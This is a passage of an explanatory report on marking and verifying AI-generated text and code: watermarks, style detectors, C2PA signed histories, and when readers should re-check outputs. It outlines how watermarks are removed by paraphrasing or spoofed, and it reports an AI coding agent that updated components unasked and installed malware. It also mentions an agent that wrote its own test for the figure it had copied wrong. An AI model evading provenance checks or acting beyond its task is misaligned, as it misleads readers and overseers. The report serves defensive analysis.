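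Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which an unmarked text should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000. For this memo, 75 green tokens would be enough. A repeated phrase can raise the count by accident, so a well-designed detector counts each phrase only once.

In one of the paper's tests, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the detector caught 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages. The passages were news-like prose from a small model, and such text allows many choices of word.

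### SynthID-Text

The green-list method changes how likely the model is to use each word. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, can avoid this by holding a tournament between words that the model has already drawn. With a single round, it works like this:

1. The model draws two candidates for the next token, using its normal probabilities.
2. A hash of the secret key, the preceding few tokens and the candidate gives each candidate a 0 or a 1.
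3. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and a random choice settles ties.

The full version has more candidates and more rounds, with a different key for each round. The detector recomputes the zeros and ones for the words in a text and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5 and marked text somewhat more.

Suppose "withstands" and "tolerates" again have a 50% chance each. Half the time both candidates are the same word, so the tournament makes no difference and the winner's number averages 0.5. The other half of the time the winner has a 1 unless both words have a 0, which gives an average of 0.75 and an overall average of 0.625. If the model is 99% sure of one word, the candidates differ in only about 2% of draws and the overall average falls to 0.505, which is very hard to distinguish from the 0.5 expected in unmarked text.

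Across all possible keys, this "non-distorting" mode picks each word as often as the model would without a watermark, so it shouldn't make an individual answer worse. A second mode slightly lowers quality to make the watermark easier to detect, according to Nature Asia's summary of the original paper.

Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for all its current models, including when customers use them through Claude Code or another company's cloud. With some older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. OpenAI has its own system, textGrain, and in October 2026 it announced watermarks for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the European Union. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and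 Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) adds that customers anywhere who build on OpenAI's models can opt in.

Few readers can look for these marks. Anthropic offers its detector as a private preview to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to selected companies that have to check their own Claude outputs. OpenAI is also starting with researchers, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. A customer who doubted Tarn's memo would probably have no way to check it for a mark.

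### Detection in ordinary prose

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of the SynthID-Text watermark on two models that anyone can download. With the detector set to a target false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 39% of marked passages of 200 tokens and 56% to 59% of those of 400 tokens. OpenAI reports that its own system catches about 80% of marked passages at 200 tokens with the same target rate, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

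Both figures are well below the 98.4% from 2023, even though the earlier test allowed far fewer false alarms. This is probably partly because Nemecek and colleagues used the non-distorting mode, which leaves a fainter pattern. In return, the watermark affected prose quality no more than changing the random numbers did. The researchers also used small models and the simplest detector, so Google and Anthropic may do better.

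Without the key, it is hard to tell even whether a model adds a watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, asked Claude models to write a sentence containing a long number and ending with one of four fruits. If a model adds a watermark, the fruit it favours should depend on the digits just before it. Claude Fable 5.1's favoured fruit did depend on those digits, but the model refused 44% of the requests, and refused some numbers more often than others. Under the rules Desyatirikov had fixed in advance, the result was inconclusive.

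Better evidence came from Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic started to mark between his two rounds of tests. Before that, the choice of digits shifted the share of the model's favourite fruit by up to 12 percentage points. Afterwards, on the same prompts, it shifted the share by up to 47 points, in a pattern much like Fable's. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic also lists as marked, still showed no clear effect.

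### Code and standard wording

A watermark needs places where more than one word would do. Program code has few of them. For example, "for (i=0; i<n;" is nearly always followed by "i++". Contracts and safety notices also use a lot of fixed wording. In Tarn's memo, the model could vary the greeting but not the temperature limit, so the watermark would be weakest in the most important part.

Nemecek and colleagues also tested the watermark on 364 programming problems. Given one marked and one unmarked program, their detector scored the marked one higher only 55% to 57% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. More than a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. In this mode, the watermark does little harm to code, mainly because it barely marks it. Users had complained that Anthropic's watermark would ruin code, but the share of correct programs rose by 0.4 percentage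 points on one model, which is within the margin of error, and fell by 3.1 points on the other.

Stronger watermarks are easier to detect but break more programs. *SWaRL* (2026) compared several methods, including the green-list method and SWEET, a variant that marks only the places where several continuations are plausible. Both detected marked code well on most tests but significantly reduced the share of programs that worked. A method that trained the model to write marked code achieved a better trade-off between the two. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) found that lowering a model's randomness improves its code but makes the watermark much harder to detect.

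Marking code after the model has finished it, using changes that don't affect what the program does, is safer. *RoCoMark* (2026) found that three such methods left close to 100% of programs working, while SWEET did worse, especially on hard problems. Variable names can also carry a mark. In *PromptMark* (2026), one version of this approach detected only 39% of marked programs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best version separated marked from unmarked code almost perfectly on one set of problems, but strict naming rules often produced unnatural names.

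Tidying up code can accidentally remove some of these marks. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) found that deleting comments, which does not affect how a program runs, greatly weakened SWEET and another leading method. Anthropic gives comments as an example of where its own watermark can appear in code, so that watermark may have a similar weakness.

### Editing, paraphrasing and unmarked models

Ordinary editing weakens a watermark by more than the share of words replaced, because the detector needs the preceding words as well as the word it is testing. Suppose an editor replaces a quarter of the memo's 200 tokens at random. If each list depends on one preceding token, a token still counts only if it and the one before it both survive, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. The excess of 40 green tokens falls to about 22.5, and z falls from 6.5 to 3.7, just below the threshold. If each list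 depended on four preceding tokens, only 24% of the pattern would survive and z would be about 1.5.

Rijo reports a similar drop in OpenAI's figures, with the detection rate falling from about 80% to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. Watermarks survive editing better in longer texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that a strictly marked text of 1,000 tokens would still be easy to detect even if an attacker knew the lists and changed 200 of the tokens.

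Paraphrasing by a second model weakens the pattern much more, and translation removes it. This can happen without any intention to deceive. If Tarn's agent passes its draft memo to another company's model to improve the style, the second model rewords it, and the memo may end up with that model's watermark or with none. People who run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can also leave out the step that adds a watermark. A missing watermark therefore does not show that a person wrote the text.

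*Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) describes strong watermarking as impossible against an attacker who adapts. The result assumes that the attacker can judge the quality of a text and generate rewritten versions of it, and that small changes can lead from one good text to almost any other. In outline, he makes a small random change, keeps it if the text is still as good, and repeats this until little of the original wording is left. He can then remove any watermark that preserves quality, even without the key. The result doesn't show that removal takes little effort, and most employees who edit a draft aren't trying to remove a watermark.

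### False marks

*Spoofing* means putting a watermark on text that the model didn't write. Someone with the key to a green-list watermark could do this by choosing green words. Without the key, a forger could query the model many times, work out which words it tends to put after others, and use those patterns in their own text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that some designs let anyone verify a mark without being able to forge it, but SynthID-Text normally uses the same secret key to add a mark and to verify it.

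A rival could more easily make an engineer's careful report look like a machine's by having Claude translate it. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the result carries its watermark even if a person wrote the original. It is less clear whether lighter help leaves a detectable mark. Stan (2026) warned in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the watermark would flag text Claude had only proofread. Anthropic replied to such worries a day later that a few corrections to grammar and punctuation might not be enough to register.

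A forger can also change a key detail in a text that carries a genuine watermark. Suppose Claude drafts a correct memo with the 60 °C limit, and a distributor changes it to 80 °C. If each green list depends only on the preceding token, the edit affects at most two of the 90 green tokens, so z falls only from 6.5 to 6.2 and the detector still reports a strong match. The same edit would invalidate a digital signature on the memo. Watermarks have to tolerate small edits to be useful, so they are unsuitable for showing that a figure is unchanged.

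### Detectors that need no mark

Commercial detectors such as Pangram identify AI text by its common stylistic patterns. They work without the model provider's help, but their accuracy depends on how differently people and models write. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because it wasn't accurate enough. Nemecek and colleagues also cite research in which such tools flagged text by non-native English writers more often than text by others, because a limited vocabulary makes text more predictable to a model.

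Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million documents written by people. The operator of a watermark can reduce this number by raising the detection threshold (requiring a z-score above 4 should cut it to about 30), but more watermarked texts will then go undetected. A style detector has less room to raise its threshold, because some people write like a model.

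### Recognising a coding agent by its style

Coding agents also have recognisable habits. Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, trained a program on 33,580 pull requests by five agents and 6,618 labelled as human. He first removed the agents' names, links and co-author lines, so the program had to rely on how the agents worked and wrote. He measured accuracy with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines how often the program is right when it names an agent with how much of that agent's work it finds.

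| Agent | F1 score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 0.98 |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.98 |
| Devin | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 0.78 |
| Claude Code | 0.56 |

The average is 0.96 if agents are weighted by their number of pull requests, but Codex wrote 65% of them. If all five agents are weighted equally, the average is 0.84. The score for telling agents from people was 0.89.

Nearly all the evidence was in the descriptions and commit messages. Copilot, for example, opened 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", while Codex wrote very little. The code itself barely helped, the reverse of what researchers have found for human programmers.

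At least 5% of the pull requests labelled as human contained an explicit sign of AI help, so it is hard to know exactly how well the program separates agents from people. Habits also change, and when Ghaleb trained a text-only version on earlier pull requests and tested it on later ones, its score for Claude Code fell to 0.43. All the data are from before August 2025. A developer could also avoid detection by telling an agent to write plainly.

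Ghaleb considers the program good enough for "triage rather than adjudication" on agents it wasn't trained on. That limit seems sensible for its other results too. A project could send suspected agent work to a second reviewer, but it shouldn't accuse a contributor of hiding AI use on this evidence alone.

### A watermark as a gate for unreviewed drafts

An organisation could try to use watermarks to catch AI text that nobody has checked. Its mail server or website would run a detector on everything about to go out and hold any marked text until a reviewer signed a statement that she had vetted it. The signature is essential because an engineer can check every figure in a draft without changing a word, which leaves the watermark in place.

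Suppose the invented organisation's 400 unvetted outputs are all watermarked AI drafts, and a reviewer properly vets the ones the gate stops, which lowers their error rate from 15% to 2%, the same as for the other 600 outputs. The detection rates in this table come from the tests on prose.

| Detection rate | Unvetted drafts that get through | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 400 | 7.2% |
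| 17% (OpenAI, a quarter of the words changed) | 332 | 6.3% |
| 39% (Nemecek and colleagues, 200 tokens) | 244 | 5.2% |
| 80% (OpenAI, 200 tokens) | 80 | 3.0% |

The gate could more than halve the error rate in the best case, but it would do little for drafts that staff had edited without checking the facts. It would also miss most code and very short messages. According to the United Nations University, the European code of practice on marking leaves out texts of fewer than 200 tokens, which would exclude many emails and tickets. And the organisation would need access to a detector for every model its staff might use.

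An organisation could add its own watermark. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) studied one way to do this, in which a model watermarks a finished text by rewriting it. But rewriting a safety notice could introduce a new mistake, so somebody would have to check it again. A provider could also trace a text to an organisation by giving each customer a separate key. Even then, the watermark would not show whether anyone there had read the text.

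The organisation doesn't need to detect text from its own agents, because the harness can hold everything they send until a reviewer signs. A watermark detector is more useful for text that employees paste in from a chatbot without telling anyone. A match would justify asking who had checked the draft, but the detector would still miss many drafts. The intern in Judge Neals's office used ChatGPT in New Jersey, and OpenAI's announced watermarks for ChatGPT cover only the EU, so a detector would probably miss the same draft if it were written today.

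## C2PA: a signed history attached to a file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, has a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. These histories, publicly called *Content Credentials*, can record who edited a text, with which program, and who published it, whereas a watermark can at best identify the model that wrote it.

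### The parts of a manifest

C2PA (2026) sets out the format in version 2.3 of its technical specification, from January. (Version 2.4 followed in April.) Each entry in a file's history is a *manifest*, which the camera or program that made or changed the file adds to it. A manifest contains:

- *Assertions*, which are single statements about the file, such as what somebody did to it. A standard manifest must record whether the program created the file or opened an existing one. Under C2PA's guidance for developers, new content also needs a source type, which can mark it as AI-generated.
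- A *hard binding*, which is an assertion with a hash of the file. The manifest usually sits inside the file, so the hash has to skip that stretch.
- *Ingredients*, which are assertions that point to earlier files used in this one. If those files had manifests, the program normally copies them into the new file.
- A *claim*, which lists the assertions with a hash of each and names the program that made the claim.
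- A *signature* on the claim.

If a distributor changes 60 to 80 in a signed PDF, the file no longer matches the hash in the binding. If he updates the binding, it no longer matches the claim, and if he updates the claim, the signature fails.

A later program may remove some assertions from an ingredient's manifest, such as where a photograph was taken, but it has to record what kind of assertion it removed. It may not remove the list of actions or the hard binding.

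### The trust list

Anyone can make a key pair and sign a manifest, so readers also need to know which signers to accept. C2PA keeps a list of approved certificate authorities, which every *validator*, the software that checks manifests, must recognise. Those authorities issue certificates to cameras and programs. A validator can give a manifest three grades:

| Grade | What the validator has established |
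|---|---|
| Well-formed | The manifest follows the rules of the format |
| Valid | The signature is also correct, and nothing shows that the certificate had expired or been revoked at the time of signing |
| Trusted | The certificate also comes from an authority that the validator accepts |

A forger who signs a file's history with a homemade certificate can make it "valid" but not "trusted". Users can add authorities to the ones they trust, and they can save individual signers in a list that the specification compares to an address book.

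Since version 2.0, C2PA's own list has been meant for certificates issued to hardware and software, so the named signer may be a product. To be named instead, Tarn Valves could run its own signing program with a certificate from a listed authority, or ask customers to add Tarn to their address books.

C2PA also runs a programme that certifies products as conforming to the standard. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that the programme relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines how the products work or reads their source code.

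### A memo with a complete history

Suppose Tarn issues its memo as a PDF and every program involved uses C2PA.

| Step | What the manifest can truthfully record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An agent drafts the memo | A document program created the file, and the source was AI | Which row of the test records the agent copied |
| An employee edits it | A PDF editor opened the agent's file and changed it | Whether she looked at the test records |
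| Tarn signs and publishes it | Tarn's system published the edited file | Whether anyone could have stopped it |

The first two manifests each contain a hash of the file at that point. The third can be an *update manifest*, a shorter type used when the content hasn't changed. It has no new hash and points to the second manifest instead.

A customer could open this file and see three manifests graded "trusted" and a history in which every entry is true, even though the memo gives the wrong limit, 80 °C instead of 60 °C. The employee may have changed only the greeting. If she had checked the memo against the records and corrected the limit, her editing software could have recorded the same action, "edited". If the agent had copied the right figure and she had spent an hour confirming it, there would have been no edit to record.

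The history can also be incomplete. C2PA recommends, but doesn't require, that a list of actions state whether it is complete. An employee who pastes the agent's text into a new document starts a new history that omits the agent. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes a similar gap for images, where a valid manifest can name a human author while a watermark in the pixels marks the picture as AI-made.

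### Recording a human review

The standard assertions in version 2.3 cover matters such as actions, thumbnails and time stamps, and none of them is specifically for human review. Version 1.1 introduced one called "Endorsements" in 2022. C2PA removed it in January 2024, along with fields that identified people. (The version history doesn't explain what an endorsement was, so it may never have meant that someone had checked the content.)

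Companies can define their own assertions under their internet domain. Tarn could create one for reviews, with the engineer's name and the records she used, and add it in an update manifest once she had finished. The assertion could apply to a single page of the PDF. But a customer's validator couldn't interpret the assertion and might ignore it.

A claim also separates the assertions its signer stands behind, listed as "created", from those the signer only passes on, listed as "gathered". C2PA gives information entered by a person as an example of a gathered assertion. So if an editor ticks a box marked "facts checked", Tarn's signature protects the tick from alteration but does not make it Tarn's own statement. Few customers would know this, and many would credit Tarn with a check it never claimed to make.

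A companion specification, *Identity Assertion*, comes closer to an endorsement because it lets a named person or organisation record their role in a file. Tarn's engineer could use it to put her name to the memo. But a customer who knew she had edited the memo still wouldn't know whether she had opened the test records.

Some software already puts a person's judgement into the signed history. *Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026) describes three add-ons for Drupal, a system for running websites. The first reads an uploaded image's manifest and proposes a grade for how much AI was used to make the image, the second records the grade the editor chooses, and the third signs the published copies with that grade included. The grade covers AI use, not accuracy, but a developer could presumably build a similar tool to record reviews. It is unclear whether any product yet uses C2PA to record that someone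 checked the facts.

### Coverage of documents, email and code

C2PA began with media files and has since moved towards text.

| Output | How a manifest can travel with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Images and video | Inside the file; live video since version 2.3 | Websites may remove it |
| PDFs and office documents | Inside the file | Copied text leaves it behind |
| Plain text | As invisible characters in the text, since version 2.3 | Software that cleans up text may delete them |
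| Email | No method of its own, though an attached PDF can carry one | The message itself has no history |
| Source code | No method of its own | Hidden characters are unwelcome in code |

The method for plain text embeds the manifest in Unicode variation selectors, invisible characters that normally adjust how the preceding character looks. Another part of the specification still gives a .txt file as an example of where embedding may be technically impossible. The hash covers the text, so correcting a comma means the manifest no longer matches.

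Code is also plain text, so a developer could in theory embed a C2PA manifest in it as invisible characters. But attackers have used invisible characters to hide malicious code, so a careful reviewer would rightly object to them. A separate manifest covering a whole folder of files would avoid this problem. Programmers have little reason to use either method, because Git already keeps a history of changes and software attestations record how a package was produced.

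So the standard works well for Tarn's memo as long as the memo stays a PDF. It is much less useful for the commits, tickets and emails that agents produce in large numbers.

### How many files carry a manifest

C2PA says that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials. Another version of its announcement says only "thousands" and includes organisations that help to develop the standard in that count. In October 2026, Government Communications announced in *Content Credentials* that the British government is trying the technology on some of its own content.

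Few images on the web seem to have a manifest when they reach the reader. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news, checks images it collects from websites for manifests. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports 15 manifests in 6,845 images up to July 2026, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two, so none had a camera maker's signature. IPTC doesn't explain on the page how it chose the images, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

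The figure is probably low both because few people sign their pictures and because websites remove the manifests. The blogger Goedecke reports that an image loses its manifest when someone sends it as a Facebook message and downloads it again. Platforms compress pictures to save space, and a manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each one. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how often platforms remove manifests.

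C2PA's remedy is a *soft binding*, which is either an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from the content. It works like this:

1. The publisher stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository.
2. A website compresses the image and drops the manifest.
3. A reader's software finds the watermark, or computes the fingerprint, and looks it up in the repository.
4. The repository returns the original manifest.

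The compressed image no longer matches the hash in that manifest, so the reader learns where the picture probably came from but not whether anyone has altered it. *Authenticated Contradictions* also cites research in which attackers made content to match another file's soft binding and so take on its history. A document's soft binding has the same drawback as a text watermark, because it could still match after someone changed a figure from 60 to 80.

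### Nikon's signed pug

In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could combine several raw images and sign the result, even if one came from a camera without C2PA.

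Nikon suspended the service and apologised for "an issue", in a statement quoted by RedShark News. But the suspension only kept new users from installing certificates, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains. Adam Horshack, who had discovered the flaw, used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying a plane. He encoded it in Nikon's raw format and used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get it signed. The result was an exact digital copy of the AI picture, not a photograph of a screen.

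The signature was genuine, but it was attached to an image of a scene the camera had never captured. Nikon decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. However, each validator has to act on the revocation, and heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites continued to accept the falsified images.

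Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. Months later, they tested an AI image signed by a Z6 III on two validators that C2PA's programme had certified. Adobe's validator accepted the signature and Verifieddit's rejected it, but neither reported the revocation.

C2PA makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because a validator that queries an authority about one certificate reveals something about what its user is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues consider this a poor trade-off. They would have validators download a complete list of revoked certificates, which reveals less, but C2PA forbids such lists.

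Even strict checking would not catch every forgery. Like GitHub's "Verified" badge, a manifest with a trusted time stamp stays valid if the signing certificate is revoked later. This keeps a news photographer's honest pictures valid when a camera fault leads to revocation, but it does the same for any forgery signed in the same week.

Camera makers can make such fakes harder to produce. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can check that the camera recorded a three-dimensional subject and not a flat picture on a screen, though as of December 2026 it works only for still images. This makes the information the camera signs more reliable, but Tarn's memo has a different problem, because nothing in its manifest was false.

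### False confidence

Golaszewski and colleagues, one of whom works at the US National Security Agency, advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They found that an attacker can replace a manifest's time stamp without being detected. They also changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified validator displayed the false location without a warning. The phone doesn't include the location in the hash. An image from an Arizona government pilot project passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

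C2PA's specification doesn't attribute ordinary metadata, such as the location, to the signer, so under its rules nobody had vouched for where the photograph was taken. But someone who sees the location on a validator's screen is unlikely to know that. Some of the researchers' suggestions were adopted in version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro, but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

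The larger worry is that readers will take a signed file for a true one. C2PA (2025) agrees that its credentials can't settle this, explaining in its answers to common questions that the credentials do not judge whether provenance data is "true". Golaszewski and colleagues reply that some promotional material has overstated what the technology does. The coalition's vocabulary adds to the confusion, because its specification defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify have not been tampered with, while most people would expect an authentic picture to show something that happened.

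The display could make this worse. C2PA recommends four levels of detail, and the first shows only that a manifest is present and whether it passed the cryptographic checks. A customer who looks only at the first level would see the same mark on Tarn's wrong memo as on a corrected one.

### Privacy and missing manifests

The World Privacy Forum points out that not everyone who makes a picture or a document wants to be identified. C2PA replies that the system is voluntary, that implementers should let creators control what a manifest includes, and that later programs can remove sensitive statements. The Forum worries that actual products could override these safeguards. An employee may have little choice if her company's software signs everything she edits, and the list of her actions is one of the parts of the manifest that nobody may remove.

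A voluntary system also raises the question of what readers will think of files without a manifest. C2PA's principles rule out value judgements about provenance data, and the standard gives no reason to treat an unsigned file as false. Readers may do so anyway, and how far they would be justified depends on how common manifests are. Suppose a share p of honest images reach the reader with a manifest and deceptive ones never do. A missing manifest then multiplies the odds that an image is deceptive by

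1 / (1 − p)

At IPTC's figure of 0.22%, a missing manifest raises the odds that an image is dishonest by a factor of only 1.002, so it is almost no evidence. If 90% of honest images arrived with a manifest, the factor would be 10. If creators signed 90% but platforms stripped half of those manifests, only 45% would arrive with one and the factor would fall to 1.8. Suspicion of unsigned files is unreasonable today, but it would become more reasonable if the standard succeeded, and it would then harm people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

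## Re-verification: where the next user should check again

A signature, a label or a recorded approval is usually enough to answer only some of the four questions from the background section. The table shows what each method can establish when it works as intended.

| Method | Who or what made it? | In whose name was it issued? | Altered since? | Has anyone competent checked it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
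| Digital signature | No, only which key signed it | Yes, if the reader knows whose key it is | Yes | No |
| Text watermark | Partly: which model probably wrote it | No | No | No |
| C2PA manifest | Partly: which programs recorded a step | Sometimes, though the signer may be a product | Yes, while the manifest stays with the file | No, unless someone adds a statement about a review |
| AI disclosure | Partly: that AI helped | No | No | No |
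| Recorded human approval | No | Partly: who approved it | Only if the record includes a hash of the content | Partly: someone took responsibility, perhaps without reading it |

Three of the cases described earlier had at least one of these:

- *The Meta post.* A footer disclosed that a bot had written the answer, but nobody had checked the advice.
- *The police report.* Senior officers appear to have approved it, but nobody had compared all of its claims with their sources.
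- *The TanStack packages.* Valid attestations linked them to the project's real pipeline, but nobody had reviewed the releases.

The last question stayed unanswered each time. A user who needs the answer has to do *re-verification*, checking the content from scratch instead of trusting its source. Nobody has time to re-verify everything, so users have to choose what to check.

### The end-to-end argument

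Network engineers faced a similar choice decades ago. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, considered a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The network might lose or change some of the data. But a fault in either computer's disk or memory, or a mistake in the copying software, could also damage the file, and a more reliable network would do nothing about those. They suggested a check at the very end:

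1. Computer A stores a checksum with the file. Like a hash, this is a short number computed from the contents.
2. After the transfer, computer B reads the file back from its own disk and computes the checksum again.
3. Computer A compares the two numbers and sends the file again if they differ.

This covers every danger along the way, and the program needs it no matter how good the network is. Checks during the transfer still help because they make repeats rarer.

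On a network at MIT, the lack of a final check allowed errors to corrupt parts of an operating system's source code. The network verified data on each hop between gateways, the computers that joined one local network to another, and programmers assumed that the data would therefore arrive intact. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and a faulty one swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes. The owners of the source code had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

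The Tarn Valves memo had a similar gap. DKIM and the company's signature protected the memo on its way to the customer, but the agent had already copied the wrong figure.

Saltzer and colleagues concluded that some functions can be completed only with the knowledge of the application at the end of the communication line. A memo's equivalent of that application is the reader who knows what the memo will be used for. Tarn can't tell which of its customers are in danger if the seal's limit is 60 °C instead of 80 °C. A customer who fits the seal to a garden tap loses nothing, but one who fits it to a heating circuit at 75 °C may have a flood.

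The comparison with file transfer is limited. Computer B can check its copy against a checksum, but a reader has no equivalent way to check whether a claim is true, and the test records that would settle the matter are at Tarn. Saltzer and colleagues called the argument a guideline and warned that identifying the ends takes care. A listener on a telephone call can ask the speaker to repeat a missed word, but someone playing back a recorded message can't, so accuracy along the way matters more for the recording. Most readers of a company's report are in the same position as the person playing the recording.

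### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an output contains a serious error, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss from acting on it, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the user's expected loss is pL. With one, the user pays c and still suffers from the errors the check misses, so the expected total is c + p(1 − d)L. The check is worthwhile if this total is lower than pL, which simplifies to

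p · d · L > c

The invented organisation has an error rate of 7.2%. Suppose a check costs $200 and finds 80% of errors. If acting on an error would cost $10,000, the check saves 0.072 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $576 on average, so it is worth making. If the error would cost $1,000, the check saves only $58 on average, so the user should skip it. The check breaks even when the error would cost about $3,470.

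What the reader knows about vetting makes a large difference:

| What the reader knows | Error rate | Average saving, $1,000 loss | Average saving, $10,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody vetted the output | 2% | $16 | $160 |
| Nothing | 7.2% | $58 | $576 |
| Nobody vetted it | 15% | $120 | $1,200 |

Someone who could be sure that the output had been through vetting would save $200 by skipping the check, even with $10,000 at stake.

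Suppose that 50 users rely on the same output and each stands to lose $1,000. None of them has a reason to spend $200 on a check that saves them $58, so nobody checks. Yet a single check would save the group $2,880, or $2,680 after paying for it, and would cost each user $4 if they split the bill.

These sums assume that:

- users know the error rate, which few do;
- they care only about the average loss, although someone whom the loss would bankrupt should check sooner than the rule suggests;
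- finding an error avoids the whole loss;
- the check causes no false alarms and no costly delay;
- all 50 users hear the result in time and believe it.

### Before an action that is hard to undo

A good time to check again is just before a step that would make a mistake much more expensive to fix. Ordering the wrong seals costs a customer only the postage if she can return them, but far more if she has already walled them into a hospital's heating system. A check at that point can also catch errors from any earlier stage, as computer B catches them all by reading the file back from its own disk.

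But people don't always recognise the step when they reach it. After an incident like Meta's, for example, access settings are easy to restore, but that doesn't undo what somebody may have seen in the meantime.

Stopping to check can also do harm that is hard to undo. A hospital that spends a week testing an urgent security fix is open to attack for that week. A last-minute check also happens under pressure, when the builders are waiting and the money is spent. It is better to do the slow part of the check early, then confirm at the last moment that nothing has changed since.

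### When an output changes hands

Someone inside Tarn can open the test records or ask a colleague which agent wrote a memo, but a customer has only the memo and the name on it. Reid and colleagues warn that agents from different organisations can jointly cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. This is a reason to check whatever arrives from outside, as many factories do with samples of delivered parts.

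But the recipient often lacks the evidence behind a claim. If she can examine only the signature and the paperwork, checking again on receipt adds little. She would do better to ask for the evidence along with the claim, such as a copy of the relevant page of the test records.

Documents can also mislead people who never look outside their own organisation. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that approves a supplier under a risk limit the company has since revised. The old and new policies were in the same search index, and the agent happened to find the old one. The paper describes a system that lets agents read only current documents that a responsible person has approved. On 30 questions designed to bring up out-of-date versions, the system produced acceptable answers 97% of the time, compared with 90% to 93% for keyword search.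 It doesn't protect against errors in the current, approved document.

Republishing or citing a document gives it new readers and often a second name, while any warning that came with it may get lost. When lawyers cited Judge Neals's CorMedix opinion, their readers had no way of knowing it had skipped review. A publisher with 50 readers like those in the example could save them $2,880 by spending $200 to check the document. But the readers bear the losses, and the publisher may face only some embarrassment, so it has less reason to check than the total savings suggest.

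A writer who quotes a claim to dispute it doesn't need to check it again, because they aren't vouching for it. A writer who has no time to check a claim can say so, as in "Tarn gives a limit of 80 °C, which we have not tested." Readers then know as much about the claim's reliability as the writer does.

### When a program acts on an output unread

Software generally carries out an odd instruction that a person may stop to question. Automatic updates spread the malicious axios versions as soon as they appeared in March 2026. According to GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning*, Dependabot added one to a public project within five minutes, and at least 895 public projects upgraded to a malicious version. In the projects GitGuardian could still examine, bots had opened 154 pull requests for the upgrade. The projects merged 95 of these, 50 of them through a bot. One project merged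 the malware 16 minutes after a bot proposed it.

GitGuardian also describes an AI coding agent that decided to update the components of an experimental project during an attack on LiteLLM, a Python package. The update installed malware, and the company found out only because the computer was unusually busy.

Requiring a person's approval for every update would slow down urgent repairs, and people tend to approve routine updates without looking closely anyway. But a program can do some checking itself, such as running tests, rejecting a figure outside an allowed range or waiting a few days before installing anything. If such a check costs 10 cents and finds only one error in a hundred, it still saves 72 cents on average when $1,000 is at stake, so it makes sense even where a $200 check wouldn't.

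### Reading the sources and running tests

A check is most useful if it rests on evidence that the producer doesn't control. For a report, this means finding each cited work and reading the relevant passage. Kate Talmor needed both steps to check the US health department's footnotes, because searching for an article shows only whether it exists.

Reading the cited passage shows that the source makes the claim, but the source may be wrong. Anyone who traced the "Build Level 3" claim about TanStack would have found that a security company had made it. Only the definition of Level 3 could show whether it was true. Important claims are worth tracing back to a definition, a measurement or an original record.

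Users can test code and physical products directly, as long as they don't reuse the producer's tests, such as the one Tarn's agent wrote for its own figure. A customer would learn more by heating a seal to 80 °C than by rerunning that test. Reid and colleagues point out that programs can verify software and that its errors show up quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified person's judgement. Independent tests should therefore catch more of the mistakes in agents' code than in their legal or market research.

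Automatic inspection can cover a lot of software. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a program that examined 91,949 packages from PyPI, the main registry for Python, over 37 days. Each day it checked roughly 2,500 packages, correctly flagged an average of 2.48 as malicious and raised two false alarms, few enough for a person to review. These figures don't show how many malicious packages it missed. The program was also designed to detect malware, so it wouldn't be expected to flag a wrong temperature.

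### Rebuilding from source

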